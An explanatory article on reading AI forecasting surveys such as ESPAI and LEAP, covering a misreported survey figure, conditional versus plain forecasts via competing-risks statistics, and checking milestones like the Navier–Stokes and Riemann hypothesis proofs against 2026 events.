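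The Institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, first reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. The body of the full report also treated the answers as the chance of each scenario, but a footnote described them as the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. The questionnaire had asked for neither of these probabilities. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch, and titotal raised it with the Institute and later wrote about it.

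Bouchard compared the mistake to confusing a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote with a forecast that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. A forecaster who predicts 55% of the vote might be almost certain that the candidate will win.

Readers can't convert the expected share of 23% into a probability of rapid progress without knowing how respondents expected the panel to vote in each case. The expected share is an average of the votes with and without rapid progress, weighted by the probability of each, so respondents with very different beliefs could all answer 23%.

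| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it otherwise | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The Institute's first wording was right only for the top row, where the whole panel always recognises what has happened.

The Institute corrected the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of the LEAP team objected to calling the error important, because the report had five main findings and several pieces of evidence for each. titotal agreed that the rest of the report was still valid, but pointed out that only a few of its 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, and that the announcement had cited this result twice.

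Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and respondents had no lower option. Someone who expected less progress still had to count that outcome as "slow", so the 28% also covers every slower future. The Institute agreed to state that the question asked for the best-matching scenario. Bouchard suspected that starting with such an ambitious scenario would also raise people's forecasts, much as the years named in an ESPAI question might influence the answers. To test this, the Institute could give a second group a list that starts with almost no progress.

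The correction fixed the report but not the underlying answers. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what panellists were meant to estimate. Some panellists probably estimated a share of votes, as instructed, while others gave their own probability of rapid progress. The 23% average combines both kinds of answer, and nobody can now separate them.

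## Reading a conditional date as a plain forecast

A survey's combined date still depends on the condition in its question. A minister who asks when human-level AI will arrive usually wants a plain forecast, which allows for wars, bans and the possibility that it never arrives. Converting LEAP's date into a plain forecast takes one multiplication, because the panellists also said how likely their condition was. To convert ESPAI's date, the minister has to estimate the probability of its condition herself and decide whether disruption and AI progress are related.

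### LEAP's date for AGI

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these chances by 80% gives the plain forecast.

| Year | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Plain forecast |
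|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The plain forecast reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The conditional forecast is 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, and 62.5% is halfway between them, so the plain median is around 2057, seven years later than the conditional median. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, but their conditional median was 2047, so their plain forecast reaches 40% three years before the experts' does.

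The remaining 20% in 2100 covers cases where the panel has not agreed by then that AGI exists, whether because it comes later, never comes, or exists without convincing most panellists. LEAP's question had no disruption clause, so panellists should already have allowed for wars and bans. Someone who gives AGI only a 40% chance before 2100 has no plain median date this century, but can still give 2050 as a conditional date.

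For one person, the multiplication is exact. For a group's medians it is only approximate, as three imaginary panellists show.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panellist | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Second panellist | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Third panellist | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panellists' plain forecasts is 16%. The error is small if the panellists who think AGI most likely also expect it soonest, which seems natural. The Institute could avoid it by multiplying each panellist's answers before taking a median.

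### The same problem in medicine

ESPAI's disruption clause is harder to remove because it concerns a separate event that could prevent the milestone. Medical statisticians call this problem "competing risks" and have studied it for decades. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines a competing event as one that makes the event of interest impossible. For example, a man who has died of heart disease can no longer die of prostate cancer.

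Ignoring competing events can badly distort an estimate. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* gives the example of five patients with one artificial hip each. Surgeons replace three of the hips (60%), and the other two patients die with theirs still in place. But the Kaplan-Meier method, the usual way to estimate how long implants last, gives a replacement risk of 100%, because it treats the two patients who died as if they had only dropped out of the study and would have needed surgery as often as the others.

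The 100% is a probability in what *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* calls "an ideal world where the other types of events do not exist". Young and colleagues call this the risk "under elimination" of competing events, and the older name is net risk. The risk "without elimination", or crude risk, is the probability in the world as it is.

ESPAI's forecast for HLMI is a net risk, with disruption in place of the patient's death. The minister wants the crude risk.

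### Removing the disruption clause

Suppose for now that a disruption would permanently end AI research, and that its timing is independent of AI progress. HLMI then arrives in a given year only if the technology is ready that year and no disruption has come first.

Let f(t) be the density of the conditional forecast, which describes how likely HLMI is to arrive around t years from now if nothing disrupts science. Let S(t) be the probability that no disruption has occurred by then. The plain probability that HLMI arrives within T years is

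P(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) × S(t) dt.

For each moment, the integral multiplies the chance of arrival by the chance that research is still going, then adds up the results. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) uses the same product for diseases. If the causes of death are independent, the rate at which animals die of one disease at a given age is that disease's own density multiplied by the chance that an animal has not already died of another.

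Applying the formula to ESPAI requires a curve for f. An exponential curve with a median of 24 years, on which the remaining chance halves every 24 years, fits the early part of the 2023 forecast well. It reaches 10% after 3.6 years, and the published forecast reaches 10% after four. Its yearly arrival rate, a, is ln 2 / 24, or about 2.9%. If disruptions occur at a steady yearly rate r, then S(t) = e^(−rt), and the integral becomes

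P(T) = a / (a + r) × (1 − e^(−(a + r)T)).

If research has a 2% chance of being disrupted each year, for example, it has an 82% chance of going ten years without disruption. On the conditional curve, HLMI has a 2.1% chance of arriving in the eleventh year, so the plain probability for that year is about 1.7%.

| Yearly rate of permanent disruption | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Plain probability by 2047 | HLMI never arrives |
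|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 24 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 3.7 | 26 | 47% | 15% |
| 1% | 3.7 | 29 | 45% | 26% |
| 2% | 3.8 | 38 | 41% | 41% |

Disruption has little time to occur before the 10% date, so it hardly affects that date. A government planning for a one-in-ten chance can therefore use the conditional date almost unchanged. The median date is much more sensitive to disruption, and each further increase in the risk of disruption moves it by more than the last.

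The correct figure is 41%. A quicker method, multiplying the 50% for 2047 by the chance of no disruption before then (62% at 2% a year), would give 31%. That is too low because it also counts disruptions that come after HLMI. If HLMI arrives in 2035, a war in 2045 can't prevent it.

The exponential curve is too steep after the median. It reaches 80% in 2079, while ESPAI's combined forecast, according to Adamczewski's reanalysis, reaches 80% only in 2110. Halving the yearly arrival rate after 2047 makes the curve pass almost exactly through that point. With this correction, disruption at 0.5% a year moves the median to 28 years instead of 26, but disruption at 2% a year moves it to about 60 years instead of 38. If permanent disruption is fairly likely, the later dates in the table are therefore minimums.

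### Disruption and the gap between tasks and occupations

ESPAI's question about all occupations had no disruption clause, and its median wait in 2023 was 93 years, compared with 24 for all tasks. The formula gives the rate of disruption needed for the clause alone to explain this gap. If both groups had the same opinion of the technology and only the occupations group allowed for permanent disruption, the rate would have to be about 2.9% a year on the exponential curve, or about 2.3% on the corrected curve.

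A rate of 2.9% a year would mean a one-in-four chance that AI research ends for good within ten years, and an even chance within about 24. Experts' estimates of the worst disasters are far lower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which is about 0.04% a year. Research could also end permanently without everyone dying, or from causes other than AI, so its rate should be higher, but 2.9% is about seventy times higher. Grace and colleagues asked ESPAI respondents in several ways about extinction or similarly severe loss of human control, and the median answers were 5% or 10%. Even 10%, spread over 93 years, is only 0.11% a year.

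Many of those catastrophes would also come too late to delay HLMI, because advanced AI would cause them. Samotsvety Forecasting, a group of forecasters, gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI were developed by 2070, with individual answers from 4% to 98%. A reader who used the 38% as the chance of disruption before AGI would get a plain date that is far too late. The group also gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. It specified that these forecasts, unlike some of its others, allowed for a catastrophe coming first, so they are already plain forecasts.

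The clause explains the early dates even less well. Disruption at 2.9% a year would move the 10% date for tasks only from 3.6 to 3.9 years, far short of the occupations group's 14. Concentrating the risk in the near future wouldn't close that gap. The exponential curve for tasks reaches 33% after 14 years. To reduce that to 10%, disruption would have to come first in 70% of the futures in which HLMI would otherwise arrive by then. If the disruption is permanent, no more than 30% of futures could still be undisturbed after that, and the plain probability could never exceed 30%. No pattern of permanent disruption that is independent of AI progress can therefore produce both a 10% chance within 14 years and a 50% chance within 93.

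### Disruptions that end

Most disruptions are temporary. The twentieth century had two world wars, a rate of 2% a year, but research resumed after both, and the second sped up work on computers. A respondent might therefore reasonably expect major disruptions at a rate close to 2.9% a year without expecting any of them to stop AI permanently.

Statisticians handle this with multi-state models, which describe how people move between states such as health, illness and death. Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj's *Competing risks as a multi-state model* treats competing risks as a special case of these models. A person can leave a transient state but not an absorbing one. In the illness-death model in *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients*, illness is transient and death is absorbing. For AI, a five-year halt in research would be a transient state,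 while HLMI and the permanent collapse of science would be absorbing states.

If disruptions occur at a rate of 2.9% a year and each stops research for five years, the median for HLMI moves from 24 years to about 27. If research then needs another five years to recover each time, the median should be close to 30.

Temporary disruptions could produce a median of 93 years only if they were almost constant. If they were short and frequent, research would have to stop for nearly three years for every year it ran. Probably no respondent expected that, although it would fit the answers. It would stretch every wait in the tasks forecast almost fourfold, putting the 10% date about 14 years away and the 50% date 93 years away, very close to the occupations group's forecast. Two points are limited evidence, but they suggest that the occupations group imagined slower progress from the start and was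 not simply allowing for disasters.

### When fast progress makes disruption more likely

The formula assumes that disruption is equally likely whether AI progress is fast or slow, which is wrong for disasters that AI causes. Many researchers take such disasters seriously. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

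Consider two equally likely worlds. In the fast world, HLMI would arrive in 10 years, with a 30% chance that a disruption comes first. In the slow world, it would arrive in 40 years, with a 5% chance. Of a hundred futures, 35 are fast and escape disruption, and 47.5 are slow and escape it. Someone who learns that no disruption came before HLMI should therefore lower her probability of the fast world from 50% to

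35 / (35 + 47.5) ≈ 42%.

The plain probability of HLMI within 10 years is 35%. A reader who assumed independence would multiply 50% by 82.5%, the overall chance of escaping disruption, and get 41%. This calculation gives the right overall chance that HLMI ever arrives, but puts too much of it in the early years.

Ordinary disasters have the opposite effect because they have more time to occur in a slow world. If the only risk were a background one of 0.5% a year, 95% of fast futures and 82% of slow ones would avoid disruption, and learning that no disruption occurred would raise the probability of the fast world to about 54%. With both kinds of risk, that probability would be about 46%. Adjusting ESPAI's date for dependence therefore requires separating the risks that grow with AI from those that grow with time.

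Dependence could also make the disruption clause fit both dates for occupations, but only if the probabilities of disruption were extreme. Permanent disruption would have to come first in 70% of the futures in which HLMI would otherwise arrive within 14 years, and in about a third of those in which it would arrive between 14 and 93 years. AI would have to be most destructive in the years before it could do everything, and far more destructive than respondents' answers about extinction suggest.

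The November 2026 forecast from Lifland and colleagues assumed no deliberate slowdown. The forecast and that assumption were linked, because the evidence of faster progress also made them want a slowdown more urgently. They argued that companies were not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher and that China could probably steal the method for training one. Ideally, they wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

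They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, presumably on the same condition. The middle of that range is 50%. A reader who thinks the overall chance of a pause is 20% might multiply 50% by 80% and get 40%. But the calculation should use the chance of a pause in the futures where AI advances this fast. If she thinks governments would be more alarmed in those futures, and puts the chance of a pause there at 40%, the plain probability is 50% times 60%, or 30%.

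Data can't show whether the risks are independent. Tsiatis proved that for any record of when animals died and from which causes, some model with independent causes reproduces the record exactly, so a good fit isn't evidence of independence. In one of his examples, 37% of animals would survive past age 10 if the first disease were the only danger. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would calculate 14% if the two diseases interacted weakly, and about 0.2% if they interacted strongly. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the assumption "untestable and unjustifiable". AI forecasters also have less data than doctors, who can study thousands of patients, because they will see only one history.

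Dependence also matters when comparing policies. Young and colleagues distinguish a treatment's direct effect on a disease from its total effect, which includes any effect through competing events. A drug that caused fatal heart attacks would reduce deaths from prostate cancer, because fewer men would live long enough to die of it. Similarly, a subsidy for AI research might bring the conditional date forward by five years but also raise the chance of an accident that ends the research. A conditional survey question can capture only the change in the conditional date, and the plain date might not move forward at all.

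Survey designers can avoid assuming independence by asking for the rate at which human-level AI arrives among futures that are still undisturbed. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* (Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher, 2025) illustrates the method with deaths from heart disease. At each point in time, the analyst looks only at patients who are still alive and under observation, and estimates the rate at which they die of heart disease. Patients who die of something else leave the group, so the analyst does not have to imagine a world without other causes of death.

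A respondent could do the same with HLMI. Suppose she thinks that in the next ten years there is a 25% chance that HLMI comes first, a 10% chance that a permanent disruption comes first, and a 65% chance of neither. The survey then asks her to imagine that neither has happened after ten years, and to take into account what this tells her about AI. She gives HLMI a 30% chance of coming first in the following ten years. Her plain probability of HLMI within twenty years is

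0.25 + 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.445,

or about 45%, however closely she thinks AI progress and disruption are connected.

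## Checking the milestones against events

ESPAI has no judge or panel to decide when a milestone has been reached, so anyone scoring its forecasts, conditional or not, has to take the question as respondents saw it, list its clauses and look for dated evidence on each one. A milestone counts as met if every clause holds, partly met if only some do, and unmet if there is good reason to think that machines still can't do the main thing it describes. Some milestones need a less definite label, such as "probably met" when the evidence comes from similar tasks, or "undetermined" when the evidence is inconclusive.

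Judging a milestone by its short label instead of the full survey question can lead to the wrong answer about whether it has been met. In their chart of results, Grace and colleagues label one milestone "Millennium Prize", after the seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Someone who saw only the label would count the milestone as met as soon as an AI system helped to solve one of the seven. But the full question requires the machine to work "without more input from humans", so whether the milestone has been met depends on what the people involved did. Problems outside the Clay list also count under the full question, which makes the milestone easier to meet in that respect.

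### Why the date of arrival is hard to fix

ESPAI counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories, such as OpenAI, could do it in less than a year, so a task becomes feasible before anyone does it. On 5 September 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI finished a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By the survey's definition, the task was therefore already feasible on 6 September 2025, although nobody could have known it then. The true date could be earlier still, because OpenAI might have finished sooner if it had worked on nothing else.

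The same definition makes it hard to say that any milestone is unmet. If no robot has wired a house, the reason may be that no robot can, or that no leading laboratory has spent a year trying. A checker would need to see a serious attempt fail, or have some other reason to think that more than a year of work remains. The dates below are the dates of demonstrations. When a leading laboratory did the work, the milestone was feasible in ESPAI's sense at least a year earlier.

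### Eight milestones in December 2026

| Milestone | Clause that decides it | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | As good as the best human entrants | Gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and 94% on a harder benchmark | Almost certainly met |
| Publishable theorems | "Routinely and autonomously", with machines choosing the theorems | Hundreds of results in October 2026, mostly on existing problems | Partly met |
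| Long-unsolved problem | "Without more input from humans" | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Met |
| Machine-learning paper | From a one-sentence question to a paper fit for a leading conference | Better than a human baseline on shorter research tasks | Probably met |
| Security flaw | Find and patch one in a project with over 100,000 users | High scores on finding flaws and on fixing code, in separate tests | Very probably met |
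| Bestselling fiction | "Good enough" for the *New York Times* list | Sales would not settle it | Undetermined |
| Folding laundry | As well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | Needs a timed comparison | Undetermined |
| Wiring a house | A whole new home, with no further help | Needs a whole house | Undetermined |

The Putnam mark is inferred from results on other mathematics tests. The website AI Forecast Ledger (2026), which grades public predictions, records that a Google DeepMind model scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 Olympiad, a contest in which school pupils write full proofs. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student several days, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. A system that can do this well on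 both tests should be able to match the best undergraduates in the Putnam.

The evidence on the security-flaw milestone comes from two benchmarks, one for hacking and one for repairing software. Epoch AI reports that by the end of 2025 the best models solved 82% of the tasks in Cybench, which come from professional hacking contests, and 80.9% of those in SWE-bench Verified, which are real problems that users reported in Python projects. Neither benchmark has a model find an unknown flaw in popular software and then repair it. But the milestone requires only one flaw in one project, and under ESPAI's definition a laboratory has a year to combine the two skills.

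The case for the machine-learning paper milestone is similar but weaker. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, the best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts. Epoch AI warns that these tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research. They also come with starting code, whereas a machine writing a paper has to design the study. "Probably met" still seems fair, since one acceptable paper at any cost would be enough.

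The bestseller milestone is awkward to check because the list is based on sales, which depend on the author's name and the publisher's marketing. A machine's novel could reach the list because a celebrity put her name on it, and a better one could fail because no publisher took it. A fairer test would have publishers' readers compare unsigned manuscripts, some by machines and some by authors who regularly make the list.

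The last two milestones need physical trials. A video of a robot folding shirts would show that it can fold, but the milestone also requires it to work as fast as a shop employee. A robot that connected sockets on a test board would have done only a small part of the work of wiring a house. All the results in the table come from work on a computer, so they provide little evidence about either task.

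### Navier–Stokes and the October results

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem is whether part of a smooth flow can ever become infinitely fast. OpenAI's attempt followed ESPAI's description closely. According to the company's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI heard rumours that two Millennium problems had fallen and set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. The agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the first one started. Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and verifying it took another 17 hours. The Free Press Journal's *What Is The Navier-Stokes Problem* puts the number of agents at roughly 10,000 and the cost in the millions of dollars.

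The proof concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it. The Free Press Journal says the prize is for the equations without such a force. But Scientific American considers the problem solved as written, although many experts had imagined it without the force. A checker who goes by the wording should accept the solution.

How much the agents relied on human work is harder to determine. According to Quanta Magazine, both OpenAI's team and a rival team relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. A human solver would have read their papers too, so using them doesn't violate the clause. The rival team consisted of Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI would not say whether it had trained its model on user data, which might have included the two men's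 private prompts. If OpenAI had trained the model on those prompts, the model would have started with unpublished human ideas about the problem.

The mark doesn't depend on that dispute. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to open problems at once, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta article summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Torres gives the total as 377, while *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives 706. By either count, machines had solved many long-standing problems without further help.

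These results also meet most of the milestone about publishable theorems. However, ESPAI's wording requires the machine to come up with the theorems as well, and OpenAI's model was mostly answering questions that people had already asked. There is at least one case of a model coming up with the theorem itself. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of its model Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had proved a related result that nobody had requested, and had offered to write it up as a paper. The milestone requires a machine to do this "routinely", so one case is not enough to meet it.

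### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. When Anthropic announced Claude's August result, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stressed that nobody, human or machine, had made progress on the hypothesis itself, which was proved three months later.

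Alpöge, a number theorist, ran the successful attempt with Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), the timeline in his note on the work runs from 6 October to 16 November 2026. On 20 November, Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper.

The next day, volunteers certified that the proof was correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Part of their work resembled checking a survey milestone, because they had to make sure the code proved the right statement. They used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the hypothesis as experts had already written it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Every step of the proof then passed checks by several separate programs.

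MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together. The argument developed from a method that had proved a version of the hypothesis for certain curves, using polynomials that vanish repeatedly at the same point. Repeated vanishing has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, late in the work, of how to imitate it. He also says that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He drafted a prose version with Claude that ran to more than 250,000 pages, and chose not to publish it.

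Claude supplied the crucial idea and presumably most of the detail, but Alpöge, an expert, steered it for six weeks, so the proof does not satisfy the clause "without more input from humans". Claude had failed at the same problem in the summer, but comparing the two attempts can't separate the effect of Alpöge's guidance from improvements in Claude, because the August result came from an unreleased research version and Anthropic may have used a stronger model by October.

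Two other forecasting questions about the same kind of event set different conditions. *LEAP*'s question counted a problem if AI solved it or substantially assisted in solving it. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires that the AI work independently and that the result be published in a peer-reviewed journal.

| Question | Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge and Claude |
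|---|---|---|
| ESPAI: no further human input | Met, by OpenAI's account | Not met, because Alpöge guided the search |
| LEAP: solve or substantially assist | Met | Met |
| Metaculus: independent and in a peer-reviewed journal | Not until a journal publishes it | Not met, because Alpöge guided the search |

### How the mathematics forecasts did

Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI gave a machine an even chance of solving a long-unsolved problem by 2050. Todd reports a median of about 2054 in the December 2024 round. Researchers had apparently become slightly more cautious less than two years before OpenAI's result, although the two figures may combine answers differently.

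LEAP's experts came closer, but they answered an easier question. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put the question to 277 experts in August and September 2025, about a year before the Navier–Stokes solution. Their median answer was a 60% chance by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

A common way to score such answers is to square the gap between the probability and what happened, counting an event that happened as 1. An answer of 81% then scores (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.04, 60% scores 0.16, and 30% scores 0.49, where lower is better. The score doesn't depend on how early the event came. Someone who was sure it would happen in 2039 would score a perfect 0 despite being thirteen years off. Questions with shorter deadlines reveal this kind of mistake. Todd, who sits on the panel, had given the event only a 7%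 chance of happening by December 2027, which scores 0.86.

Events continued to surprise forecasters after September. Williams reports that LEAP's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In June, the median date from 17 Metaculus forecasters was December 2035. That date could still prove accurate, because the Metaculus question has stricter conditions and a journal may take years to review a proof that nobody can yet explain.

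One milestone being reached early doesn't prove that the median forecast was unreasonable. Someone who gives many separate events a 10% chance each should see about one in ten of them happen. But mathematicians, AI researchers and superforecasters all expected this result later than it came, and few of them seem to have given much probability to it happening this soon.

### Forecasts with a deadline

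Benchmark forecasts can be scored more fairly, because each can be checked on a set date whether progress has been fast or slow. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited them mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. They tended to be early in their careers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
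|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

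This group forecast the benchmarks well, except for a large miss on Cybench. Some respondents had thought that companies would be reluctant to report high scores in hacking. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, and the forecast of public concern was three times too high. These forecasters, who watch AI closely, were apparently better at extrapolating test scores than at predicting how customers and voters would behave.

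LEAP's panel was more cautious about FrontierMath. In 2025 its median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The actual score passed both in 2026. Todd's forecast, higher than most, was 32% by the end of 2026. He attributes his error partly to guessing that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would fall halfway back to the older trend. He also says he had not appreciated that on such benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

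Todd compares the groups' forecasts over eighteen months and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months took six to eighteen months. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached $100 billion in July 2026, while superforecasters had predicted $90 billion for December. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

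AI Forecast Ledger gives the leaders a worse record. By September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample. The site also marks a prediction as missed whether it is a month or a decade late, while Todd looks at the length of the delay. The leaders could therefore have missed most of their deadlines and still have been closer to the truth than the superforecasters.

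### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how many hours a human expert would need to complete it. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel to forecast the length of the longest software tasks that any model would complete by the end of the year, at a success rate of 80%. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

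Nearly all the growth the panel expected for the rest of the year had therefore come within three weeks. Some respondents may have answered after the new figure appeared, in which case they expected almost no further progress in seven months. Todd had forecast 6 hours by the end of 2026 and in October considered that on track.

If the figure reaches 6 hours, it will have roughly doubled in the eight months after early May. At that pace, it would reach 8 hours around April 2027. The median date for 8-hour tasks was 2030 among LEAP's experts, 2028 among the superforecasters and 2037 among the public, so even the superforecasters' date would be somewhat late.

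### Which kinds of work came first

ESPAI's respondents expected at least seventeen years to pass between AI solving Putnam problems and solving a famous unsolved problem, with publishable theorems coming in between. Navier–Stokes was solved little more than a year after the Olympiad gold medal, and before machines were routinely choosing which theorems to prove.

Todd had also expected a gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. In mathematics that gap turned out to be small, perhaps because a computer can check a new proof as easily as an old one.

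AI programming also improved faster than most forecasters expected, though less consistently. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast a score of 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. AI Digest's respondents, however, overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

It is harder to tell whether physical work has fallen behind. ESPAI's respondents put house wiring in 2040, ten years before the famous mathematics problem. If no laboratory could get a robot to wire a house within a year of trying, the respondents had the order backwards. But the order in which demonstrations appear depends on what laboratories choose to attempt as well as what they could do, and mathematics has had an unusual amount of attention. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a few days of work on the Millennium problems, and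 a comparable effort on wiring would need robots, building sites and much more time.

### Solving problems and doing research

In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to this use of famous problems. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that a solution is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want, and that companies harm mathematics by treating its problems as a benchmark.

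The Riemann proof, which came two months later, fits their argument well. Mathematicians valued the problem because they expected a solution to reveal new methods, and Maier notes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole proof. People will have to work out an explanation or have machines do it. Alpöge expects the proof can be greatly simplified.

The objection doesn't change any mark in the table. ESPAI's question about an unsolved problem requires only a solution, and a checker can't add a requirement for insight after the event. The objection matters more for the occupation of AI researcher and for HLMI, because those milestones include explaining results and deciding what to study next.

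Some evidence suggests that people still do much of that work in other sciences. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics, analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. When scientists developed a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. They also followed up on about a third of their requests. Liao and colleagues point out that speeding up some tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks remain slow. However, the study covers how scientists chose to use one product, and a researcher may choose her own question even if a machine could choose it for her.

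### From one milestone to the date for everything

In 2023 the forecast wait for the unsolved problem was 27 years, but the actual wait was less than three, about a ninth as long. If every other forecast in the survey were wrong by the same factor, the 24-year wait for HLMI would have ended in the middle of 2026. Machines could not do every task better and more cheaply than people by then, so much of the error must be specific to mathematics.

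Because HLMI requires every task, the early arrival of one gives a respondent a reason to change her date only if it tells her something about the rest. How much it tells her depends on why mathematics came early. Suppose that she considers two explanations equally likely. In one, AI is improving quickly at everything, and HLMI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2047. In the other, mathematics is special because computers can check proofs, and the chance is 30%. Her overall probability is 50%. If she thinks that such an early result had a 30% chance under the first explanation and a 20% chance under the second, she should now give the first explanation 60%. Her probability of HLMI by 2047 becomes

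0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.54.

A surprise of this size in mathematics therefore moves Williams's forecast for everything by only four percentage points. The effect would be larger if she thought the same abilities would soon speed up AI research. She considers this possible because proving theorems resembles some of the mathematical work involved in making models more capable.

In Epoch AI's review, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the 2025 benchmarks about equally well. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People can predict the same test scores and still disagree about how much those scores have to do with a machine that can do every job.

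The record is also biased, because by December 2026 a milestone forecast for 2040 can have arrived early but can't yet be late. Anyone who scores only the milestones that have arrived will therefore find that the forecast dates were too late. The 2025 survey avoids this because all its questions came due together, and its errors ran in both directions. ESPAI's 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027, so that forecast will soon offer a similar check. If machines miss that date, it would count against the idea that AI is ahead of schedule at everything. A robot electrician arriving early would count strongly in its favour, because no computer can check a house's wiring the way it checks a proof.
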